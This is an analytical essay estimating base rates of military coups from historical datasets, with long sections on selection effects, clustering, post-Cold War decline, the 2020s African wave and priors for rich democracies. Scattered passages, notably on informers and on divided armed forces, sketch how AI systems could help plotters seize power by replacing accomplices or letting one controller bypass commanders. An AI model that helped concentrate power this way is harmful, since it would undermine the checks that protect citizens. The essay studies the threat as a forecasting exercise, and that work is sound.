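The starting estimate for how often plotters take power should be 2.0 to 3.6 percent. The 8 percent figure is how often a country has any coup event, including the arrest of plotters who had not yet acted. Using it as the risk of a successful coup would overstate that risk by a factor of two to four.

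### Plots that the authorities stop or nobody reports

Failed coups and plots are easier to overlook than successful coups. Missing events therefore make estimates of the attempt rate too low and of the share of attempts that succeed too high, but they have little effect on estimates of the rate of successful coups.

The growth of the Cline data fits this pattern. Between versions 2.1.3 and 2.2.2, the number of recorded successful coups rose 7 percent, from 443 to 472. Failed attempts rose 16 percent, from 352 to 408, and conspiracies rose 37 percent, from 205 to 281. As a result, the success rate excluding conspiracies fell from 55.7 to 53.6 percent. The Cline Center found most of the additional events in other researchers' lists, so further searching would probably lower the rate again.

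Adding conspiracies to the attempts would correct for real plots that the authorities stopped, but it would also count plots that governments made up.

If all 281 stopped conspiracies had been real and had gone ahead, and 53.6 percent had succeeded, there would have been about 151 more successful coups, and the successful-coup rate would have been 4.8 percent instead of 3.6. The real effect would probably have been smaller, since the authorities are more likely to catch careless plotters. But the calculation leaves out unrecorded plots, and nobody knows how many there were.

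A forecaster needs this correction only if they expect the security services to stop a different proportion of plots than in the past, because the rate of 3.6 percent already reflects the plots that the authorities stopped. If plotters could replace human accomplices with AI, fewer people could inform on them. More plots would then reach the stage of an attempt, and the historical rate of successful coups would be too low.

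### Plotters who wait until they expect to win

People who fail in a coup risk prison, exile or death, so they have good reason to wait for a favourable moment. Let p be the chance of success, B the value of winning and C the cost of failing. An attempt is worthwhile if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as p > C / (B + C). If failure costs as much as success is worth, the plotters need a better than even chance. If it costs three times as much, they need a chance above 75 percent. Baker and colleagues use the same condition in their model, where it determines whether each potential participant joins.

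Some plotters must have been too optimistic or willing to accept poor odds, because only about 50 percent of coup attempts succeed. If all plotters had judged their chances correctly and none had acted below 50 percent, the average would be higher. The success share therefore does not show that plotters act as soon as their chances are even. Some may accept poor odds because waiting can also be dangerous. When Idi Amin seized power in Uganda in 1971, President Obote was trying to remove him from his command.

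The share of recorded coup attempts that succeeded describes only the attempts that plotters chose to make, not the chance that a random attempt would succeed. Suppose 100 groups would like to seize power. Four have an even chance of success and go ahead, while the other 96 would have a 5 percent chance and do nothing. The recorded success share is 50 percent, but if all 100 groups tried, only about 7 percent would succeed. A forecaster who guesses how many people might try to seize power with AI, and assumes half would succeed, is likely to overestimate the risk.

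The successful-coup rate avoids this problem because it counts only actual events, so it already reflects the fact that most people who would like to rule a country never try to seize it. This makes it a better starting point than multiplying a guessed number of attempts by the historical share that succeeded.

Selection may also explain why the share of attempts that succeed varies so little between regions. In Powell and Thyne's original list, plotters succeeded in 51.5 percent of 169 attempts in Africa, 48.3 percent of 145 in the Americas, 45.8 percent of 72 in the Middle East and 55.9 percent of 59 in Asia. In Europe they succeeded in only four of 12, but with so few attempts, a share that low would occur about one time in five even if the true chance of success were 50 percent.

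If plotters everywhere wait for roughly the same odds of success before acting, the success rate is a poor measure of how hard it is to overthrow a particular government, because fewer people try where coups are difficult. If AI made coups easier, more groups would reach those odds, and the number of attempts could multiply while the success rate stayed near 50 percent.

Plotters may see more opportunity when the economy is weak, the regime is young and the government is less democratic. In the panel, income per head grew by an average of 1.9 percent in country-years without a coup and 0.2 percent in those with a failed coup, but shrank by 2.1 percent in those with a successful one. The average regime had lasted 16.9 years in country-years without a coup, 11.5 years where a coup failed and 5.7 years where one succeeded. The average score on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 (most autocratic)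 to +10 (most democratic), was −0.5 in country-years without a coup, −2.4 where a coup failed and −4.0 where one succeeded.

These averages are weak evidence about causes, because a successful coup can damage the economy, lower the democracy score and restart the count of the regime's age. Baker and colleagues reduce this problem in their regressions by using the previous year's values, but they do not mention doing so for the averages. About a third of the country-years also lack data on growth. The high success rate of popular coups is weak evidence for a similar reason, since people may join a coup because they see it winning.

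### Countries that have one coup after another

*Count of coups by Powell and Thyne*, the documentation for a copy of the data that runs to 2015, lists 474 attempts in 96 countries, which leaves more than 90 countries with none. If the attempts had been spread at random across some 190 countries, fewer than 20 would have had none. Bolivia had 23 attempts, Argentina 20 and Sudan 14. By 2023 Sudan had reached 17, and eleven countries accounted for 154 of the 491 attempts, or 31 percent.

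Some countries may have many coups because they have lasting weaknesses that invite them. Another explanation is that each coup makes the next one more likely, by showing soldiers that it can be done and leaving a ruler with little legitimacy. The leader of the team that compiles Colpus takes the second view in Deccan Chronicle's *Madagascar Military Power Grab Highlights Africa's Coup Problem Beyond the Sahel*, writing that people who take power in a coup often lose it in the same way. Andry Rajoelina came to power in Madagascar in March 2009 with the help of an elite military unit. In October 2025 the same unit sided with protesters against him, and he fled. The Council on Foreign Relations also thinks coups tend to "beget more coups". The country totals can't distinguish between the two explanations, because a country that was fragile throughout the period would also have had many coups.

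Clustering makes the rates less certain than the number of coups suggests. If the 245 successful coups on Powell and Thyne's list were independent events, a 95 percent confidence interval for the successful-coup rate would run from about 1.8 to 2.3 percent. If instead each first coup led to two more, there would be only about 82 independent events, and the interval would widen to 1.6 to 2.5 percent. Clustering does not raise or lower the estimate, and the uncertainty it adds is smaller than the difference between the two datasets.

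Because coups cluster, the worldwide average of 2 percent is too low for a country that has just had a coup and too high for one that has gone many decades without any. Powell and Thyne's list includes no attempts in the United States, so 2 percent almost certainly overstates its risk of a conventional coup.

Clustering also makes the worldwide average misleading over long periods. Suppose half of all countries have a 4 percent risk of a successful coup each year and the other half have none. The average is 2 percent, and applying the formula to that average gives a 45 percent chance of at least one successful coup in thirty years. But the vulnerable countries have a 71 percent chance and the others have none, so a country picked at random has only a 35 percent chance.

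## The decline of coups after the Cold War, and the new wave since 2020

The average of 2 percent a year also combines decades when coups were common with decades when they were rare. The starting date that gives the better prior depends on why coups became rarer and whether the same causes would restrain someone with advanced AI.

### Seven decades of attempts

Coups were most frequent in the mid-1960s, when Latin American armies often overthrew governments and many African states were newly independent. *Political Fragility* (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2024), an International Monetary Fund working paper, uses Powell and Thyne's data up to September 2023 and counts 18 attempts in 1966, more than in any other year. Powell and Thyne record 12 successful coups in each of 1963 and 1966. They also found smaller peaks in attempts in the mid-1970s and the early 1990s.

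Coup attempts averaged 12 a year worldwide in the 1960s and three a year from 2010 to 2019, the fewest of any decade. The regional percentages that Cebotari and colleagues give for 2000 to 2023 imply 75 attempts. Fifteen of those came in 2020 or later, which leaves about 60 for 2000 to 2019, or three a year.

The Conversation reported that 2018 would be only the second year in a century without a coup, after 2007. This count must include failed attempts, because no coup succeeded in 2015 or 2016. Pew Research Center (2017) described the overthrow of Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe in November 2017 as the first seizure of power anywhere in three years. A year without an attempt was no sign that coups were ending, because at an average of three attempts a year, about one year in twenty should have none by chance.

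The clearest breakdown by decade covers Africa and comes from *Coups in Africa*, by the US broadcaster Voice of America (VOA). It uses Powell and Thyne's data up to October 2023. The last row of the table below adds four later attempts.

| Period | Attempts in Africa | Successes | Success share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1959 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 1960–1969 | 41 | 25 | 61% |
| 1970–1979 | 42 | 18 | 43% |
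| 1980–1989 | 39 | 22 | 56% |
| 1990–1999 | 39 | 16 | 41% |
| 2000–2009 | 22 | 8 | 36% |
| 2010–2019 | 17 | 8 | 47% |
| 2020–2026 | 18 | 11 | 61% |

Africa had as many coup attempts in the 1990s as in the 1980s, so the decline there began about a decade after the Cold War ended.

The share of coup attempts that succeeded rose and fell, but it did not decline along with the number of attempts. Powell and Thyne found that the worldwide share fell from about 1980 until the turn of the century and then rose sharply, with 12 of the 18 attempts between 2003 and 2010 succeeding. Quartz's *Coups d'etat have become less common but more successful* reports a rising success rate, while GZERO Media's *The Graphic Truth* describes coups as both rarer and less successful. Both probably read too much into small numbers. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, at least 12 out of 18 would still succeed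 about one time in eight.

### The cases since 2020

From 2020 to September 2023, plotters attempted 15 coups and succeeded in ten. They took power in Mali in 2020; in Mali, Chad, Guinea, Sudan and Myanmar in 2021; twice in Burkina Faso in 2022; and in Niger and Gabon in 2023. Index on Censorship lists the five failures: Niger and Sudan in 2021, Guinea-Bissau and São Tomé and Príncipe in 2022, and Sudan again in 2023.

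*Beyond Coup Events* (2026), a paper from the United Nations Development Programme, describes three more attempts in late 2025. In Madagascar, an army unit announced on 14 October that it was taking control of the state. The new authorities say this was legal, because the National Assembly had started to impeach the president and the constitutional court had declared his office vacant. The African Union disagreed and suspended Madagascar the next day. In Guinea-Bissau, senior officers reportedly detained President Embaló on 26 November, a day before the election results were due. In Benin, soldiers attacked the president's residence on 7 December and announced on state television that they had removed him, but loyal troops regained control by mid-morning.

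Powell and Thyne seem to count all three cases: Madagascar, Guinea-Bissau and Benin. Using Powell and Thyne's data, Yekple and Mitkov (2026) report 111 successful African coups since 1950 and 112 "attempts", which must mean failures, in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*. In October 2023, VOA reported 109 successes and 111 failures. The two additional successes match Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau, and the additional failure is presumably Benin. If so, the count omits the failed 2024 attempt in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which ADF Magazine includes in the wave.

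UNDP also counts eleven successful African coups since 2020, in nine countries, although it lists two for Sudan and one for Mali, while VOA lists the reverse. ADF Magazine's figure of eleven countries appears to be the number of coups.

The attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 is harder to classify. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) calls it a mutiny by young soldiers, many of whom had been fighting jihadists and were angry about their losses. They took other soldiers hostage at the capital's air base and held out for hours, until the presidential guard and Russian troops defeated them. Powell and Thyne would not count a mutiny that did not target the leader. But *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026) quotes a security source who said that the soldiers had tried to enter the presidential palace.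 State television also went off the air for about an hour. This makes a coup attempt more likely than not, which supports Powell and Thyne's provisional entry.

These four bring the total since 2020 to 19 attempts and 12 successes. The count may be slightly too low, because the sources for the years after 2023 mainly cover Africa.

### Rates for three periods

To compare periods, the number of coup attempts worldwide in the 1990s has to be estimated. Africa had 39 attempts in that decade. It accounted for 40 percent of the world's attempts before 2000 and 71 percent from 2000 to 2023. If its share in the 1990s was halfway between the two, the world had about 70 attempts.

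The number of successful coups in the 1990s is also an estimate. If plotters elsewhere succeeded as often as those in Africa, about 29 of the decade's 70 attempts succeeded. With roughly 21 more successes from 2000 to 2019, the total for 1990 to 2019 is about 50.

The number of countries has also grown. Cebotari and colleagues' sample has 192 countries, which gives about 5,800 country-years for 1990 to 2019. Subtracting these from the total given earlier leaves about 5,500 for 1950 to 1989.

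| | 1950–1989 | 1990–2019 | 2020–December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | About 346 | About 130 | 19 |
| Successes | About 185 | About 50 | 12 |
| Country-years | About 5,500 | About 5,800 | About 1,330 |
| Attempt rate | 6.3% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Success share | 53% | 38% | 63% |
| Successful-coup rate | 3.4% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The attempt rate fell by more than half after 1990, whether the estimate of Africa's share of attempts in the 1990s is as low as 40 percent or as high as 71 percent. Across that range, the rate was between 5.8 and 6.6 percent before 1990 and between 2.0 and 2.7 percent in the following thirty years.

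Coup attempts have been slightly less frequent since 2020 than in the 2010s, averaging 2.7 a year. Attempts surged at first, with 15 up to September 2023, or about four a year, but only four more followed in the next three years.

Successful coups did become more frequent after 2019. Powell and Thyne count 227 through the end of 2010 and 245 through late 2023. Of the 18 added, eight came from 2011 to 2019, a rate of about 0.5 percent per country-year, and ten came after 2019, a rate almost twice as high. Even this increase could be due to chance. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a gap this large would still appear about one time in ten, and more often if one coup makes the next more likely.

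The wave is also almost entirely African. Africa's attempt rate rose from 3.1 percent per country-year in the 2010s to 4.8 percent since 2020. The rest of the world had roughly a dozen attempts in the 2010s, but only one in the count since then, in Myanmar.

### Why coups became rarer

During the Cold War, the superpowers sometimes backed military takeovers against governments they disliked, and GZERO Media attributes part of the decline to their loss of interest. The superpowers also made it easier for plotters to keep power. Powell told VOA there was effectively an unwritten rule that "if you controlled the capital, you were recognized as legitimate". The timing only partly fits this explanation, because coups had been declining since the late 1960s, and in Africa the number of attempts did not fall in the 1990s.

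The end of superpower sponsorship would probably make little difference to a coup in the United States or China, where plotters could hardly have counted on such help anyway. Elsewhere, AI might bring sponsorship back, because a government or company with advanced systems could lend them to plotters abroad.

In *Electoral Reversals* (2011), political scientists Hein Goemans and Nikolay Marinov found that the vast majority of successful coups before 1990 installed a leader durably in power, whereas most later ones led to competitive elections. They attribute the change to international pressure. In *A coup for democracy*, Goemans points out that the Soviet collapse largely ended a major source of aid to poor countries, which left their rulers more dependent on Western donors. The countries that relied most on Western aid were the first to hold elections after their coups.

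Having to hold elections after a coup could also explain why fewer people attempted one, since plotters need better odds when winning is worth less. If failing is as bad for them as winning used to be good, and having to hold elections halves the value of winning, the chance of success they need rises from 50 to 67 percent.

However, the theory also predicts that the remaining attempts should succeed more often. In Africa, the share that succeeded instead fell from 53 percent before 1990 to 41 percent in the following three decades. The difference is small enough to be chance, and governments may have become better at defending themselves, but there is no sign of the predicted rise. Elections may also have been a weaker constraint than they seem. Oxford University Press (2016) reports that most countries with coups after 1991 did not become stable democracies, and that rulers often rigged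 the elections they held.

Donors can only influence a ruler who needs their money. The United States and China do not depend on foreign aid, and a ruler whose AI systems ran a productive economy would need it even less. Trade sanctions might still hurt, particularly if the ruler needed foreign chips or chipmaking equipment, but other countries would also suffer large economic losses if they cut off trade with either country.

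Regional organisations have also adopted rules against coups. The Organisation of African Unity agreed a common policy against unconstitutional changes of government in 2000, which fits the timing of the decline in African coups better than the end of the Cold War does. Its successor, the African Union, still had six countries suspended in April 2026. But suspension alone does not remove a junta, and in the successful cases neighbours also used or threatened force. According to Axios' *Coups are making a comeback* (2022), a 2015 coup in Burkina Faso collapsed within a week because of domestic resistance and a threat of intervention. Nigeria sent air and ground support to Benin in 2025. However, the junta that took power in Niger in 2023 stayed despite sanctions and a threat of intervention from the West African bloc ECOWAS.

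No regional organisation could credibly threaten to intervene in the United States or China. The UN Security Council could do little, because both countries can veto its decisions. VOA notes that China and Russia used this power in late 2021 to block new sanctions on Mali's coup leaders.

Economic growth may also help explain the decline. Cebotari and colleagues found that growth was on average more than one percentage point lower in the year before a coup than in calm times. In a statistical model they trained on data from 1970 to 2019, economic instability and weak policies raised the predicted risk of a coup until the 1990s, but improvements in both lowered it for most of the following two decades. They stress that neither method establishes causes. According to The Conversation, growth helped stabilise Asia, but Latin America escaped its cycle of coups despite dire economic conditions.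 Only five of Latin America's 142 coup attempts since 1950 came after 2000.

Economic growth makes coups less likely mainly because it leaves fewer soldiers and citizens discontented enough to support one. It would do less to prevent a coup by someone who needed AI systems instead of soldiers. Rapid growth from AI could even make control of the state more valuable.

Rulers have also tried to protect themselves from their armies by promoting loyal officers, rotating commanders, purging suspected rivals and building separate forces that can fight the regular army. The NewsHawks' *There have been about 475 global coup attempts since 1950*, a reprinted survey of research, reports that some studies found these separate forces reduced coups, some found no effect, and others found effects that depended on how researchers measured them.

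Niger illustrates why the results might differ, since a presidential guard strong enough to stop a coup is also strong enough to carry one out. General Tchiani commanded the guard when he overthrew the elected president in 2023, and the guard helped save him from mutinous soldiers in August 2026.

Of the five explanations, the division of the armed forces matters most for AI-enabled coups. Division works because a plotter must win over several commanders who distrust each other. If every unit relied on the same AI systems, whoever controlled those systems could bypass the commanders. Separate systems would preserve the protection, but a ruler who wanted a self-coup would have good reason to merge them.

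### Why plotters began to succeed again

Worsening security in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, is the best-supported explanation for the recent coups. UNDP argues that long insurgencies discredit civilian governments and anger the soldiers who fight them. In April 2025, militants killed 54 soldiers in northern Benin, and the plotters who tried to seize power eight months later complained that their fallen comrades had been neglected.

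In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), Salah Ben Hammou, a scholar of coups, describes a feedback loop in which juntas take power by promising security and fail to provide it, and the lower-ranking soldiers who bear the losses then turn against them. The mutineers in Niger's failed coup included soldiers from the southwest, where the army had suffered some of its heaviest losses.

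Plotters may also have learned that they could seize power without being punished. Powell told Axios in 2022 that the international community seemed ineffectual and that citizens appeared more willing to tolerate coups. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger have since left ECOWAS and formed their own alliance, and Niger's junta now has Russian troops to protect it. These changes weaken the restraints that donors and neighbours once imposed. Public support has also helped the plotters. Yekple and Mitkov argue that many Africans want generals to remove bad leaders and then return to barracks, although the generals often stay in power.

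Coups may also spread across borders. Cebotari and colleagues found that 65 percent of coup attempts since 1950 came within five years after a coup in a neighbouring country. But neighbours often face the same insurgents and economic shocks, so this does not prove that one coup inspired the next. The pandemic is a less convincing explanation for the whole wave, because coups continued after it ended.

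Most of these causes are old. Cebotari and colleagues trained their model only on data up to 2019, yet it gave a high probability to most of the coups of 2020 to 2023. So the wave probably reflects worse conditions in a vulnerable region rather than a worldwide change in what causes coups. Insurgency and poorly supplied soldiers would not motivate a coup in the United States or China. Impunity is more relevant, because a plotter who expected no outside punishment would have less to lose, but outsiders never had much power to punish a coup in either country.

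### How the starting date changes the prior

The table below shows how the prior for a successful coup changes when only the period varies. All estimates use Powell and Thyne's definition and are for an average country.

| Reference period | Yearly rate | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1989 | 3.4% | 29% |
| 1950–2023 | 2.0% | 18% |
| 1990–2026 | 0.9% | 9% |
| 2011–2019 | 0.5% | 5% |

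The highest rate is about seven times the lowest. Using the Cline Center's data instead of Powell and Thyne's changes the whole-period rate by less than a factor of two, so the starting date can matter considerably more than the definition. If successful coups became rarer to the same extent under the Cline Center's definition as under Powell and Thyne's, the Cline Center's rate of 3.6 percent would fall to about 1.6 percent for the years since 1990.

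The period since 1990 is the better reference class, and using it lowers the prior from 2.0 to about 0.9 percent a year. One argument for the older, higher rate is that aid conditions and regional rules would not restrain a plotter in a leading AI state. But removing those restraints would not recreate the conditions of the 1960s, when many states were new and superpowers competed to install friendly governments. The United States and China also did not owe their stability to donors and neighbours. Starting in 2011 would lower the prior further, but that figure depends on only eight coups, and it has already proved too low for the world as a whole since 2020.

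## Why coups happen mostly in poor states, and what that says about rich ones

The prior of 0.9 percent a year describes an average country, but most coups happen in countries very different from the United States. In the list that Powell and Thyne published in 2011, Africa accounts for 169 of the 457 attempts (37.0 percent), the Americas for 145 (31.7 percent) and Europe for 2.6 percent. (The paper gives 36.5 percent for Africa and 31.9 percent for the Americas, which don't match its counts.) Between 1950 and 2010, Africa had roughly 2,500 country-years of independence and Europe roughly 2,000, so the attempt rate was almost 7 percent a year in Africa and 0.6 percent in Europe. Europe's rate of successful coups was about 0.2 percent a year.

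Income separates countries by coup risk better than region does, since "the Americas" puts Bolivia together with Canada. Cebotari and colleagues put the probability of at least one coup attempt at 28 percent for the poorest fifth of countries and below 5 percent for the richest fifth. These probabilities must cover more than one year, because attempts occurred in only 2.6 percent of country-years in their data for 1970 to 2019. If they cover a decade, they correspond to about 3.2 percent a year for the poorest fifth and at most 0.5 percent for the richest.

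Coup risk also varies with political regime. Almost 92 percent of attempts since 1950 took place in autocracies, including those that hold elections, and 53 percent of these succeeded. If about a third of all country-years were democratic, there were 5.7 attempts per 100 country-years in autocracies and 1 in democracies. These figures probably exaggerate the gap. The same percentages imply only about five successful coups against democracies, yet armies have overthrown elected governments in Brazil, Greece, Chile, Argentina, Thailand and Mali, among others. The likely reason is that a successful coup turns a democracy into an autocracy, so a dataset with one regime label per year may record the coup as one against an autocracy.

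The most detailed breakdown is by the age of the population. In *Population Age Structure and the Vulnerability of States to Coups d'État*, Cincotta (2023) fitted a curve to the Cline Center's data on successful coups from 1995 to 2019, excluding countries with fewer than 500,000 people. The yearly rates below are calculated from his five-year estimates.

| Median age of population | Chance of a successful coup in five years | Yearly equivalent |
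|---|---|---|
| 20.5 or less | 11.7% | 2.5% |
| 20.6–25.5 | 6.4% | 1.3% |
| 25.6–35.5 | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| 35.6–45.5 | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 45.6 or more | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The United States and China both belong in the fourth row. The low figures at the bottom depend partly on the shape of the curve, which Cincotta fitted to young and old countries together. Coups in countries with a median age between 25.6 and 45.5 were twice as likely as coups in younger countries to be palace coups, in which a faction of the ruling government takes over, and nearly twice as likely to begin with a mass uprising.

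### Poverty, weak institutions and the coup trap

Young populations, low incomes, weak courts and recent coups usually occur in the same countries, so any one of them will predict coups even if it doesn't cause them. Wealth itself may prevent coups, in which case a rich country is safe for as long as it stays rich. But wealth may only accompany whatever prevents them, such as officers who obey the law, and a country could lose that protection while staying rich.

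In their classic paper *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, Londregan and Poole (1990) studied 121 countries from 1950 to 1982. They estimated the effect of income on coups and the effect of coups on income at the same time, because either could produce a correlation between the two. Low income made a successful coup significantly more likely. A coup also made further coups more likely, even after they allowed for poverty. They found little evidence that coups slowed income growth.

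In *Thailand, Ghana and the Military "Coup Trap"* (The Globalist, 2005), an extract from his book, the economist Benjamin Friedman cites a "classic study", evidently Londregan and Poole's, in which each doubling of income per head cut the probability of a successful coup by 40 to 70 percent, depending on the region. If that held at every level of income, a country 16 times as rich as another (four doublings) would have 1 to 13 percent of the poorer country's risk.

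These numbers warrant caution for two reasons. First, Londregan and Poole took their coups from the *World Handbook of Political and Social Indicators*, which defines coups very broadly. Powell and Thyne later checked 584 of the *Handbook*'s events and rejected 276, many because they were rebellions or plots. Second, Friedman describes the coup trap as a loop in which instability slows growth and poverty then leads to more coups, but Londregan and Poole's results support only part of this loop. They found that coups lead to more coups, but did not find that coups lead to poverty.

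Later events weakened Friedman's choice of examples. In December 2005 he contrasted Thailand, which had escaped poverty, with Ghana, which had not. The Thai army overthrew the government nine months later and again in 2014. Ghana, still the poorer of the two, has had no successful coup since 1981.

Cebotari and colleagues examined many more possible causes. They trained a random forest on 55 predictors, all measured the year before the one being predicted. A random forest is a statistical model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts country-years by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether growth was below 2 percent. To see which predictors mattered, the researchers calculated how far each one moved the estimated risk of a coup attempt above or below the average.

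The share of old people in the population was the most important predictor in the model, followed by the time since the last coup. The risk dropped substantially only after about 23 years without one. Income also mattered, but only up to about $2,500 per head, which contradicts the idea that every doubling of income lowers the risk. The threshold is hard to interpret because the income figures are not adjusted for inflation, and $2,500 bought several times as much in 1975 as in 2019. The model may also attribute some of the effect of wealth to the population's age.

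In the same study, weak growth raised the risk of a coup far more in countries that were already poor, unequal or badly governed. Economic shocks had almost no effect on that risk in countries with strong institutions. If this pattern holds, a deep recession in a rich democracy would do little to raise the risk of a coup.

Other researchers find that income level has little effect of its own. *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters* (Galetovic and Sanhueza, 2000) reports that a recession raised the probability of a coup attempt the following year by 47 percent, while income per head had a weak effect. Its theory concerns autocracies, where plotters treat a recession as evidence that the ruler is incompetent. *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, a project by master's students at the London School of Economics covering 150 countries from 1980 to 2024, also found poverty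 to be a weak predictor. The military's influence over the government was more than six times as important as any other variable.

These results are compatible if poverty makes coups possible by leaving a state unable to pay its soldiers or build courts that people obey. In that case, poverty would add little to a model that already includes the army's political influence, even if poverty is the underlying cause. The army's influence is also a flawed predictor, because officers who already dominate a government have completed part of a coup.

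Weak institutions are also partly a result of coups. Cebotari and colleagues found that the rule of law, control of corruption and regulatory quality all declined after successful coups, and that many such measures stayed low for years. So when a country with many coups has weak institutions at one point in time, it is hard to tell from that alone which came first.

The best-supported causes of a coup are recent coups and economic crises. Long-term poverty probably acts mainly by weakening institutions. This ranking is tentative because none of these studies was close to an experiment. The evidence suggests that a rich state's safety from coups depends less on its wealth than on an army that stays out of politics and officials who expect the law to be enforced.

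### What coup forecasts can and cannot do

Forecasters can use these patterns without knowing which are causal. They usually measure a model's accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen country-year with a coup attempt than to a randomly chosen one without. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

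Predictive Heuristics, the website of the forecasters Andreas Beger and Michael Ward, reports an AUC of 0.81 for test forecasts of coup attempts from 2010 to 2019. Cebotari and colleagues' model scored 0.878 for 2020 to 2022, years that were not in its training data. Of the ten countries that had coup attempts in those years, all but Myanmar were among the 25 that the model rated most at risk.

A model with a high AUC can still give many false alarms. Of the 25 countries that Cebotari and colleagues ranked riskiest, 16 had no coup attempt. Beger and Ward therefore also report a measure based on precision, the share of a model's warnings that prove correct. Averaged over stricter and looser warning thresholds, it was about 5 percent for the test forecasts, so most warnings were wrong. This was still about four times the 1.2 percent expected from random warnings, since 1.2 percent of country-years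 had an attempt.

Even the highest forecasts of a country's coup risk are low. In *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, Ward and Beger (2017) gave Burundi the highest risk of any country, a 12 percent chance of a coup attempt that year, with Turkey at 10 percent and Russia at 6 percent. Forecasts are low because the world has only a few attempts a year and several dozen countries where one is conceivable, and because the final trigger is often something no dataset records, such as a president's decision to dismiss a commander.

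The same forecast gave the United States a 2 percent risk and ranked it 103rd of 161 countries. This figure is unsuitable as a prior. Predictive Heuristics' *Taking stock of the risk of coups d'etat in 2017* explains that the models rated the United States as riskier because of its infant mortality, which is high for a rich country. The forecasts were also too high overall, because Ward and Beger had trained the models on decades when coups were common. They added up to about five attempts for 2017, an average of 3.1 percent per country. Even 2 percent is more than the average country's actual rate in the 2010s. The ranking is more reliable than the percentages, but the models cannot measure well the margin by which it places the United States at lower risk than many states that have never had a stable democracy.

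### What rate to assign when there have been no coups

For old, rich democracies, a direct count would be better than a model, but there are apparently no successful coups to count. *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*, a post on the statistics blog Skeptonomics, uses a well-known dataset of political regimes to follow 25 democracies from their fiftieth year onwards. None became a dictatorship in a total of 1,076 country-years. A successful coup would normally end a democracy, so presumably none of them had one. The post selects countries by age, not income, but most old democracies are rich.

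The observed rate is 0 / 1,076, or zero. As a forecast this is useless, because it would mean that a coup is impossible. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be without making such a long run of quiet years surprising. If the yearly risk is p, the chance of N years without a coup is (1 − p)^N. Set this equal to 5 percent, so that a higher risk would have produced such a quiet record less than one time in twenty:

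(1 − p)^N = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to p = 3 / N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With N = 1,076, it gives 0.28 percent, or about 1 in 360. Skeptonomics reports a slightly higher limit of 0.34 percent because it uses a stricter cut-off of 2.5 percent.

The rule of three gives a ceiling, not a best guess. To get a best guess one has to say what seemed plausible before looking at the data, and a common choice is to act as if one had already seen half a coup in one country-year. This sounds odd, but it is a standard way to express near-ignorance, and it keeps the estimate from being exactly zero. After N real country-years without a coup, the estimate is

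0.5 / (N + 1) = 0.5 / 1,077 = 0.046 percent

or about 1 in 2,150. The result depends on how much one assumes at the start. Skeptonomics prefers an older formula, 1 / (N + 2), which amounts to having seen one coup in two country-years and gives 0.093 percent. Another option is to begin with the world's rate since 1990, 0.9 percent, and treat it as worth 100 country-years of evidence. The estimate is then 0.9 / 1,176, or 0.077 percent.

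| Method | Yearly rate | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0 | Never |
| 0.5 / (N + 1) | 0.046% | 1 in 2,150 |
| Starting from the world rate | 0.077% | 1 in 1,300 |
| 1 / (N + 2) | 0.093% | 1 in 1,080 |
| Rule of three (ceiling) | 0.28% | 1 in 360 |

The regime data end in 2008. The same 25 countries have since added about 425 country-years, apparently without a successful coup. Including those years would lower every figure by a little under a third.

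Skeptonomics quotes the political scientist Adam Przeworski, who wrote before the 2020 election that the chance of either side in the United States refusing to respect an election result was 1 in 1.8 million. Within months, the defeated president refused to accept the result. A dataset of a few thousand country-years is too small to support such an estimate.

In *Is democracy in danger?*, Treisman (2021) makes a more careful estimate of the risk of democratic breakdown, based on a country's income, political history and other factors, and calls the odds for the United States extremely low. Good Authority puts the US risk in 2016 at less than 1 in 3,000 a year, down from a peak of almost 1 in 25 in the nineteenth century. By the same model, the risk was 78 times higher in Germany in 1932 and 203 times higher in Chile in 1972 than in the United States in 2016, or about 2.6 and 6.8 percent.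 Treisman's US figure is close to the 0.046 percent above, although it covers every kind of breakdown, including those caused by elected leaders. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both estimates rely on much the same historical cases.

Skeptonomics argues that the 1,076 country-years are not independent and that the true risk is more likely between 0.2 and 1 percent. Whether this is right depends on what the years have in common. If the danger depends on who is president, each four-year term should count as one observation. That gives 269 terms with no breakdown, and an estimate of 0.5 / 270 = 0.19 percent per term. This is still 0.046 percent a year, so this grouping does not change the annual estimate.

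The risk could be much higher if the danger comes from events that affect all countries at once. Suppose that old democracies are perfectly safe in normal years, but that each has a 20 percent risk in a rare worldwide crisis. The dataset covers 63 years, with an average of 17 old democracies in each. A crisis would very likely have brought down at least one of them, so almost certainly none of the 63 years had one. But this gives us only 63 observations, instead of 1,076 country-years. By the rule of three, crises could still occur in up to 3 / 63 = 4.8 percent of years, and the average risk could be as high as 0.2 × 4.8, or almost 1 percent a year. Advanced AI would be a worldwide change of this sort, so the lack of coups in old democracies before it cannot rule out that it is dangerous.

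The age limit of 50 years is also somewhat suspect, because Skeptonomics chose it after seeing that the risk no longer changed beyond that age. Chile fell only about ten years short of the limit, having held regular elections for about forty years when its army seized power in 1973. One successful coup in the sample would triple the estimate, from 0.5 / (N + 1) to 1.5 / (N + 1).

### Coups in richer countries

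The claim that rich democracies are safe should survive the cases that seem to contradict it. The table lists the most awkward ones.

| Case | Outcome | Years since competitive elections resumed |
|---|---|---|
| France, 1958 | Government gave way under military pressure | 13 |
| Greece, 1967 | Coup succeeded | 21 |
| Argentina, 1976 | Coup succeeded | 3 |
| Spain, 1981 | Coup failed | 4 |
| Thailand, 2006 | Coup succeeded | 14 |
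| Turkey, 2016 | Coup failed | 33 |
| South Korea, 2024 | Self-coup failed | 37 |

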